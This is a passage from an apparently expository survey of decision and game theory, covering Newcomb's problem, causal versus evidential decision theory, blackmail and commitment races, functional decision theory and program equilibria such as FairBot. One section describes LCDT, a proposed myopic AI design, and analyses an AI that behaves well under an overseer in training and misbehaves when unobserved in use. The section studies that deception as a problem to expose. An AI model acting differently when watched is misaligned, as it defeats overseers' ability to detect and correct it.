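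Treating one's own choice as evidence means regarding it partly as an event to predict, as an outsider would. Several philosophers have denied that anyone can do this while still deciding. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Spohn himself argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should give the agent no probabilities for her own acts. The economist George Shackle (1958) thought that if someone could predict which option she would take, she would have nothing left to decide. But James Joyce argued in a 2002 reply to Levi that people who are still deliberating can have beliefs about what they will do.

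These philosophers make an exception for later choices. Itzhak Gilboa (1999) observed that a person can be quite sure she won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. He suggested that we treat tomorrow's decision as a different agent's, which she can predict as she would anyone else's. So at move 1 of the centipede, Ann can predict what she will do at move 3.

Most formal models of games break the rule because, in them, a player knows her own choice. Every other option is then contrary to fact, so the models need closest worlds to evaluate it. Bonanno prefers to describe what the player believes before she chooses. At that stage she thinks "if I leave at four, I will avoid the traffic", not "if I had left at four, I would have avoided it". Her choice is rational if it is best according to those earlier beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore make different choices, only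 one of which is rational.

This removes the need to compare a player's actual choice with an imaginary one, but it doesn't settle whether she may expect cooperation if she cooperates and defection if she defects, since she can believe both without having a view about which she will do. It does create a difficulty for translucency, because Capraro and Halpern assume that a player always has an intended strategy to switch from. Their model therefore suits someone who has provisionally decided to cooperate and is tempted to defect, but not someone who is still undecided.

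### Cooperation when the other's choice is unknown

Experiments suggest that some people connect their own choice with their opponent's. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had students play Prisoner's Dilemmas, sometimes telling them what the other player had already chosen. When students weren't told, 37% cooperated, compared with 16% when they learned that the other player had cooperated and 3% when they learned that the other player had defected.

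Someone who would defect in both known cases should also defect when she doesn't know which she is in, provided that her forecast of the other player's choice doesn't depend on her own. Kindness alone can't explain the result, because if it made her value mutual cooperation more, she should also cooperate when she knows that the other player has. On these figures, at most 19% of players would cooperate in at least one of the known cases, which is about half of the 37%.

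Shafir and Tversky suggested that people engage in *quasi-magical thinking*, acting as if their choice could influence the other player's while knowing that it can't. Capraro and Halpern propose translucency as a way to make this precise. A player who doesn't know the other's choice may worry that he will detect her defection and change his choice. If she already knows his choice, she has no reason to worry about this, so she defects. Alternatively, people who are uncertain may not work through what they would do in each case, which also fits Shafir and Tversky's account.

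### Translucency and other experimental findings

Capraro and Halpern use the same idea to explain when people cooperate more. In their description of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b. Cooperating is then rational for a translucent player if aβb ≥ c. The payoffs used here correspond to b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to each result. If people vary in a and β, more of them should cooperate when b is larger or c is smaller, and experiments have found that they do.

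The model also predicts opposite effects of group size in two other games. In a *public goods game*, each of N players has a dollar and may contribute it to a common pool. Every player then receives ρ, which is less than a dollar, for each dollar in the pool. Contributing is rational for a translucent player if aβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5, aβ must be at least 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.1 in a group of eleven. The threshold is lower in the larger group because more people might notice a failure to contribute and stop contributing themselves.

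In a price war, by contrast, the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. A firm that keeps its price high earns something only if all the others do too, which has probability β^(N − 1). If β is 0.9 and the lowest permitted price is half the high one, keeping the price high can't be rational with eight or more firms, whatever the value of a. In experiments, larger groups contribute more to public goods and cooperate less on prices, as the model predicts.

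Several rival theories do worse. According to Capraro and Halpern, Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion makes no clear prediction about group size in the public goods game. McKelvey and Palfrey's theory that players make random errors can't produce more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nearly 80% of people cooperated in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. However, a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, predicts all the same patterns as translucency, so those patterns are no reason to prefer translucency to it. Shafir and Tversky's result is a better reason, because concern for other people's payoffs can't explain it unless something else changes when the other player's choice is unknown.

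The main objection to the translucency account is that most of these experiments involved anonymous strangers at computers, who had no way to detect each other's intentions. Capraro and Halpern answer that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where faces and gossip do reveal intentions. They cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous, but when Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many such studies in 2017, they found no overall effect. Capraro and Halpern recommend a more direct test, which is to measure how likely people think others are to notice a change of mind. Cooperation would be rational only if people put that probability at 10% or more when the benefit is ten times the cost, and at 50% or more with the payoffs used here.

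## How should an agent choose against an opponent who can predict it?

An opponent who predicted an agent's decision yesterday poses a different problem from a leak that a firm's decision might cause. The agent can't change the prediction now, but if the opponent predicts well, her choice is evidence of what he predicted. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether she should take that evidence into account, starting with a case in which the predictor isn't hostile.

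### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, naming it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

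| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an act by what the agent should expect, given that she performs it:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s).

Here a is the act, s is a possible state of the world (in this case, a prediction), P(s | a) is the probability of s given that she does a, and u is her payoff. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so she should take one.

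*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause:

U(a) = Σ P(a > s) · u(a, s),

where P(a > s) is the probability of the counterfactual "if she did a, s would hold". Stalnaker proposed this in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it. Since her act can't affect a prediction already made, P(a > s) is simply P(s), whichever act she considers. If she thinks the million is there with probability p, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more. She should therefore take both, whatever p is.

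CDT thus assumes the independence condition whenever the agent's act has no effect on the other player, while EDT lets the agent forecast the other player's choice separately for each act. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. With these sums of money, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right just over 50.05% of the time.

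People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that everyone who took both boxes got $1,000 more than they would have by taking only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two sides. Before the prediction, it is rational to become the sort of person who takes one box, because that affects what the predictor will do, but taking only one is still irrational once the boxes are filled.

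### Does the choice add any evidence?

EDT seems to give bad advice when an act is a sign of a bad outcome but not a cause of it. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for coffee and heart disease, and coffee is harmless. Drinking coffee is evidence of the disease, but giving it up wouldn't prevent it. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT doesn't recommend giving it up. The drinker can already feel the craving, which gives her as much evidence about the gene as drinking would. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because it relies on a feeling the agent can notice in herself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows the beliefs and desires on which the prediction was based learns nothing more about it from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

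DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses the tickle defence to argue that everyday life contains few real Newcomb problems. When a job candidate resolves to be bold, the resolution gives her a more confident manner, and the interviewer responds to it. This is ordinary causation. If she arrives shy and then acts boldly, her boldness can't change the first impression she has already made.

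The defence is weakest against the opponents who matter most here, those who know more about how the agent decides than she does. Simon Huttegger (2023) used a model of deliberation to bring EDT and CDT into agreement on Newcomb's problem, but noted that they may still disagree if the predictor has this advantage. An opponent who had studied the agent closely, or had a copy of the program that makes her decisions, could have it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's approach to a problem in which no decision seems to stay right once the agent has made it.

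### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper turned this into a decision problem, now known as *Death in Damascus*. Death's appointment book is written weeks ahead from reliable predictions, and the man dies if he is in the city it names. He knows all this and must choose a city.

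Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, and the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x. The probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. CDT uses that one figure to evaluate both cities, with these results:

| Probability he gives to going to Aleppo | Chance of survival in Aleppo, by CDT | Chance of survival in Damascus, by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
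| 0.25 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

The more certain he is that he will choose one city, the better the other one looks. Under EDT, his chance of survival is 10% in either city, so he has no reason to move, and he should stay if the camel costs anything.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, introduced a test that applies to such cases. A decision is *ratifiable* if it is still the best one given the beliefs the agent would have after making it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. William Harper and Paul Weirich later adapted the test to CDT. Under their version, neither city is a ratifiable choice, because a man who had decided on Aleppo would think that Death was probably there and wish he had decided on Damascus.

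If the man chooses the city by tossing a coin, and Death can't foresee how it will land, the book is right only half the time. Once he has decided to toss, he would think the two cities equally dangerous and have no reason to change his mind, so tossing is ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. In matching pennies, two players who each predict the other well can both reach a ratifiable choice by tossing their coins, and that pair of choices is the game's Nash equilibrium.

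But CDT gives the man no reason to pay for the coin. Tossing it gives him a 50% chance of survival, and in every row of the table at least one city gives him a chance of 50% or more. If he follows CDT, he would therefore refuse to pay even a cent to raise his actual chance of survival from 10% to 50%. Arif Ahmed made an objection of this kind in "Dicing with Death" (2014).

Another response is to look at how he would deliberate. In models that Skyrms and Eells explored, an agent works out which option looks best, shifts some probability towards it, and then recalculates with the new probabilities. If the man starts at x = 0.25, Aleppo looks better, so x rises. If x passes 0.5, Damascus looks better, so it falls. With small enough steps, he settles at 0.5. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) both accept that rational deliberation can end in a set of probabilities instead of a decision.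 Arntzenius thinks the regret that follows when the man goes to one of the cities counts against the choice, whereas Joyce thinks CDT gives correct answers even where the agent is sure to regret whatever he does. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

Being undecided is also less useful to the man than tossing a coin, because his uncertainty about what he will do protects him only if Death shares it. At x = 0.5 he is indifferent but still has to go somewhere. If Death knows that he always breaks ties by staying at home, the book will list Damascus.

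### An offer that loses money

Nobody profits from the man's death, and he can't avoid the appointment. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, adapted the problem so that the predictor makes money and the agent can decline to take part. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his predictions are right 75% of the time.

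The box she buys is empty if he predicted correctly, so it contains $3 only a quarter of the time. On average it holds $0.75, which is $0.25 less than she pays, so by EDT she should buy nothing.

By CDT, she should buy. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that he predicted she would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. A box that is at least 50% likely to contain $3 is worth at least $1.50, and it costs $1. Her purchase can't change what is inside, so she expects to gain at least $0.50. Once she has paid, however, she takes her choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

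Careful deliberation doesn't help her. As she leans towards one box, she comes to think that it is empty and the other is full, which makes the other seem worth buying. If she ends up indifferent between them, each still looks worth at least $1.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend the case so that the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and she expects, as an outsider would, to lose $0.25 by doing so. She therefore pays the $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

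### How causal decision theorists can reply

The seller can profit from a causal decision theorist by predicting her only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that no one could predict her well enough. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in each box he predicts she won't buy. She will value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box she buys will contain about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, he can predict it perfectly.

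She could instead toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee the toss and fills one of them, she finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. However, under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box she expects to hold more money, so she may not bother. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching her and emptying both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a causal decision theorist will pick a box without tossing, as before.

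Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because she has none unless she can flip a coin. If she had decided on one box, she would prefer the other. If she had decided to buy nothing, she would believe that both boxes were probably full and would want to buy one.

Some changes to CDT work better. She could follow the plan that CDT would have had her commit to on Monday. She would then never pay the $0.20, since planning to buy nothing is better than paying. But the seller has already made his prediction by Monday, so CDT would still have her plan to buy a box, and she would still lose $0.25 on average. A more effective change is to consider two forecasts instead of one, with the first box probably empty in one and the second probably empty in the other, and to judge each box by whichever forecast is worse for it. She would then buy neither. In Newcomb's problem she would still take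 both boxes, because both are worth $1,000 more than one under every forecast. This change makes her too cautious, since she will also turn down good offers whenever she takes a bad enough forecast seriously.

The causal decision theorist might also call such cases irrelevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They find the reply unattractive because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which philosophers use to argue *for* CDT. Their example is a fairer test than asking who ends up richer. Any theory does badly in a problem that rewards people for following a different one, but here she gives away money she could have kept.

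### A message that exploits EDT

EDT avoids the seller's trap, but a predictor can exploit it in another way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI program that invests in shares. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of the companies it has invested in, which would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and, having read the program's code, predicts perfectly whether it would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

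Under EDT, the program should pay once it gets the message because, given the message, a program that pays has no scandal and loses $100 million, while one that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program that would pay gets the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from the rare real scandals. A program that would refuse loses only $0.6 million on average. Under CDT, the program correctly refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal occurred.

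### Choosing a policy

Both exploits work because the predictor responds to how the agent decides, while the agent evaluates one act at a time. *Policy-level* decision theories instead judge the agent's whole rule for responding to situations, including how that rule affects anyone who predicts it. The philosopher David Gauthier advocated choosing plans in this way. More recent versions include *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed.

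A blackmail example shows what difference this makes. A blackmailer threatens to expose the agent unless she pays. Paying costs her 3 and exposure costs her 10. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay, his predictions are wrong with probability e, and he always exposes people who refuse. An agent who would pay gets a threat with probability 1 − e and loses 3(1 − e) on average. An agent who would refuse gets one only by mistake, with probability e, and loses 10e. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

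10e < 3(1 − e),

which means that e is less than 3/13, or about 23%.

| Blackmailer's error rate | Average loss if she would pay | Average loss if she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.85 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2.10 | 3.00 |

Once he has threatened her, she should pay under either CDT or EDT, because paying costs her 3 and refusing costs her 10. A causal decision theorist can still see the advantage of refusing if she thinks about it early enough. With an error rate of 10%, she would pay up to 1.7 to bind herself to refusing before the blackmailer makes his prediction. A policy-level theorist refuses even without having bound herself, because refusing is the rule she would have wanted to follow.

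The difference between them remains when the blackmailer has already gathered his evidence. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher copies an AI program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost both him and the program at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he copies the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay.

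Under CDT, the program has no reason to rewrite itself, because doing so can't affect the copy the researcher uses to make his prediction. Depending on how one models the case, the program might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten, since it expects the blackmail anyway and would rather be able to give in. FDT treats the program and the copy as running the same decision rule, so whatever the rule selects, it selects for both. If the rule selects rewriting, the researcher will foresee this and won't use the virus. But to compare the options, the program has to suppose that a fixed rule selects something it doesn't select, which is logically impossible.

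### The race to commit first

Refusing protects the agent only because the blackmailer's threat depends on what he expects her to do. He can remove that protection by committing to threaten everyone, whatever he predicts. An agent who would refuse then always loses 10, while one who would pay loses 3. Suppose that he predicts perfectly, that a payment gains him 3 and that exposing her costs him 2, because it reveals him as a blackmailer. The agent's payoff comes first:

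| | Blackmailer threatens only if he expects payment | Blackmailer threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent would pay** | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| **Agent would refuse** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |

If he knows she will refuse, his best response is to leave her alone, but if she knows he will threaten regardless, her best response is to pay. Each would therefore like to commit first and let the other adjust, as in the game of chicken.

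Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that she hasn't committed yet, in which case she will pay when she learns of his commitment. By committing, he expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, compared with nothing if he waits and she commits to refusing. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he has already committed. By committing to refuse, she expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, compared with 3 if she gives in. Given these beliefs, both should commit. If both do, he exposes her, and they get the worst outcome in the table.

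A player who waits for better information may learn that the other side has already committed, and would then have to give way. Each player therefore has a reason to commit early, while knowing little about the other. DiGiovanni argues that updateless decision theory doesn't end this race to commit. An updateless agent can gather information first and then act as a wiser version of her past self would have wanted, so she need not rush into a commitment that overlooks something obvious. But two updateless agents will each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, so they are in effect choosing at the same time, and their demands may be incompatible.

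A common suggestion is that everyone should commit to asking for a fair share and rejecting unfair demands. DiGiovanni replies that this fully solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it. An agent can't count on her opponent to adopt it just because she has, unless their ways of deciding are closely linked. Two agents who follow the same decision theory could still start from different probabilities or notice different evidence about each other. An opponent who expects most people to give in may therefore demand more. DiGiovanni thinks game theory and decision theory don't rule out aggressive demands, but doesn't expect them to be the norm, since fair demands are acceptable to more opponents and so less risky.

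### Paying for an outcome that did not happen

An agent who refuses blackmail under a policy-level theory does so for a benefit in a situation she knows she isn't in, the one where nobody threatened her. *Counterfactual mugging*, posed by Vladimir Nesov in 2009, isolates this feature. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. He tells her truthfully that it landed tails.

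By CDT and EDT, she should refuse, since paying only loses her $100. But if she considers policies from before the toss, and the predictor makes no mistakes, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. The predictor's mistakes hardly matter. If he is wrong with probability e, paying is the better policy when

5,000(1 − 2e) > 50,

so he has to be right only slightly more than 50.5% of the time. An updateless agent therefore hands over the money.

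The natural objection to paying is that the coin has landed, and no payment can now get her the $10,000. A defender can compare her to someone who has lost a favourable bet and should pay up. But a bettor agreed to the terms beforehand, whereas this agent never did and pays because she would have agreed.

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, a reader argued that CDT would also lead an agent to commit to paying, so the theories don't really differ. DiGiovanni answered that CDT recommends committing only if the agent can do so before the predictor examines her, because the commitment then causes him to treat her better. If she faces the request without having had that chance, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. On this view, competition favours agents whom others observe and then treat well, but not agents who act as if others had been able to observe them when nobody was.

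### Do policy-level agents really do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defended functional decision theory (FDT) partly on the ground that agents who follow it do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects with the case of a woman who is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying $1. She will never face a similar choice again, and the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay. According to FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

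Whether a policy-level theorist would advise refusing depends on the predictor's error rate, e. If the payment is c and the harm from exposure is h, refusing is the better policy only when e is less than c/(c + h). When the payment is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million predictions. At any higher error rate, paying is better. Schwarz's example still counts against FDT, but only when the blackmailer is almost infallible, and then a person who would refuse would almost never receive the threat.

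Schwarz also argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on what one measures. Among people who have already received a threat, those who follow CDT lose less, but people known to follow FDT may receive fewer threats over a lifetime. An engineer trying to build a successful agent would care about the lifetime total, but even that depends on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes FDT agents.

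His *Procreation* case makes a similar point. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he therefore has children, and he is worse off than a man who follows CDT. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that the comparison is unfair because the two men face different probabilities. If the father had followed CDT instead, a son who followed FDT would have no children and live happily.

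Schwarz instead proposes changing what an agent wants and leaving CDT as it is. In the blackmail example, exposure leaves the agent 7 worse off than paying. If she would gain more than 7 in satisfaction from taking the blackmailer down with her, refusing is the best choice even after the threat, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Anger may work similarly for people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. This solution keeps her reasoning simple, but she must already have the feelings, and she will act on them even when they do her no good.

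DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to taking one box, agrees that there is no clear competitive pressure towards FDT or similar theories. A causal decision theorist can commit to resisting exploitation whenever the commitment would influence someone. The two sides still disagree about cases where it is too late to commit. In those cases, CDT identifies the best act for someone already in the situation, while a policy-level theory identifies the best rule for someone who might end up in it.

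### An agent that ignores its influence on others

Policy-level theories have the agent consider more ways in which her decisions are connected to other people's. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* instead proposes an AI system that assumes it cannot influence any other agent's decisions. The aim is to prevent deception, since such a system has no reason to mislead people.

The L in LCDT stands for "lonely". An LCDT agent starts with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Before choosing, it removes the last arrow from every path that leads from its own decision to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then forecasts those decisions with probabilities that don't depend on what it does now. LCDT therefore imposes the independence condition even when the other person will see the agent's move and respond.

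One of the post's test cases shows how this could expose a badly behaved system. An AI system encounters a situation first in training, where an overseer is watching, and again in use, where nobody is. It can't tell the two apart. Misbehaving in training earns it 1, after which the overseer stops it. Behaving well in training earns nothing but lets it continue, and misbehaving in use earns it 4. A system that always misbehaves gets 1. One that misbehaves half the time averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5, so it has a reason to behave well some of the time. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so it expects to gain nothing by behaving well in training, but it does expect to gain by misbehaving in use. Since it can't tell which situation it is in, it always misbehaves, and the developers can catch it in training.

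The drawback is that the agent can't deliberately get anyone to do anything. According to the post, it could not even ask a human to open a door, because it would assume that the request had no effect. If a person rewarded it for good answers, it would be indifferent between answers, since it would expect the same reward for all of them. The proposal is therefore to use such agents mainly to simulate other systems, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

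Against an opponent, an LCDT agent makes by design the same mistake as the government that strengthened its northern border crossing and expected infiltrators to keep to their old routes. It can't deter anyone, because it never expects a threat or a commitment to change what others do. It would refuse to pay a blackmailer, but only because it would assume that paying couldn't affect whether he exposed it. For the same reason, it would not pay a shopkeeper who wanted the money before handing over the goods.

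The safeguard also depends on the model correctly identifying which parts of the world are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells and signals, with no single part marked as making a decision, there is no arrow to remove. The agent could then work out how to manipulate that person as it would work out how to operate a machine.

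## What if the players can read each other's programs?

A predictor with a copy of an agent's program knows as much as anyone could about how the agent decides. In a *program game*, both sides have this advantage. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

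The independence condition doesn't apply to the choice of program, because the text a player submits can affect what the opponent's program does. Halpern and Pass's firms feared that a change of strategy might leak, but here the opponent's program can always see the change. Even a causal decision theorist should therefore take the opponent's reaction into account when choosing a program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

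In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described similar programs in the 1980s, and later writers call them *CliqueBots*.

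Tennenholtz extends the idea to all games with finitely many players and actions. A player's *threat point* is the lowest average payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium can produce a set of average payoffs exactly when the players could get those payoffs by independently choosing actions or mixtures of actions, and each player gets at least her threat point. To reach such an outcome, all the players submit the same text. If the texts match, each program plays its player's part in the outcome, but if one player's text differs, the other programs hold her to her threat point. Unlike an incumbent's empty threat of a price war, this punishment is credible, because players can't change their programs after submitting them.

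The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Another equilibrium is two copies of a program that has the agent cooperate 80% of the time and her opponent cooperate always. She then averages 2.2 and he averages 1.6, which he accepts because any other program would get him at most 1. He would prefer the reverse arrangement, so the players can still disagree about which program to submit.

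Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment. A programmer could write the bot to accept several texts, but only those she had thought of in advance.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. One such program, *FairBot*, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode the text of a program, so arithmetic can express statements about a program's output.

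Suppose FairBot meets *DefectBot*, which defects against everyone. If only true statements can be proved from the axioms, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and gets 1. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it.

It is harder to see what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which occurs. Write □S for "there is a proof of S". Löb's theorem states that if we can prove □S → S ("if there is a proof of S, then S is true"), we can prove S itself. So we can prove □S → S in arithmetic only for statements that we can already prove there, which is surprising because it seems that we should be able to prove it for any statement.

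Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If there is a proof of A, the second program will find it and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so by step 1 both would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove them. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
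4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It also holds for programs that search only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough, and for FairBots in different programming languages. Two FairBots are in equilibrium because no program can get more than 2 against a FairBot.

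The result depends on which action needs a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines *CupodBot*, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a high enough search limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. Since two FairBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect.

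The same symmetry implies that FairBot and CupodBot must take opposite actions when they meet with equal search limits. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. The outcome of this match had been an open question. Duclaux and colleagues proved the result for one proof system and had a computer check the argument.

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with *CooperateBot*, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, CooperateBot fails the second condition. Proving that condition requires an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because FairBot defects against DefectBot when it finds no proof that DefectBot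 will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove on its own that no such proof exists.

The table shows what the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | A reworded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program is best against every opponent. Someone could write a program that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, and PrudentBot would get 1 against it. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally. They also caution that their results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly on impractically long computations.

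### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

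When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations. At each level, the program cooperates with probability ε without running another simulation, so the chain is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, each chain contains 19 simulations on average.

Now suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability q against this one. She will meet cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so her average payoff is

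1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below one half, this is largest when q is 1, where it equals 2, so she can't gain by deviating. With ε at 5%, DefectBot averages 1.10 and the program that simulates it averages 0.95. Unlike FairBot, the simulating program loses slightly to an unconditional defector. Oesterheld compares the simulating program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

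Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation has a practical advantage, because one can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. But the original method fails with three players, because each program would have to simulate two others. With ε at 5%, every simulation would start 1.9 more on average, and the process might never end.

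Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of levels of simulation. Their programs can then reach any payoffs the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

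### The five-and-ten problem

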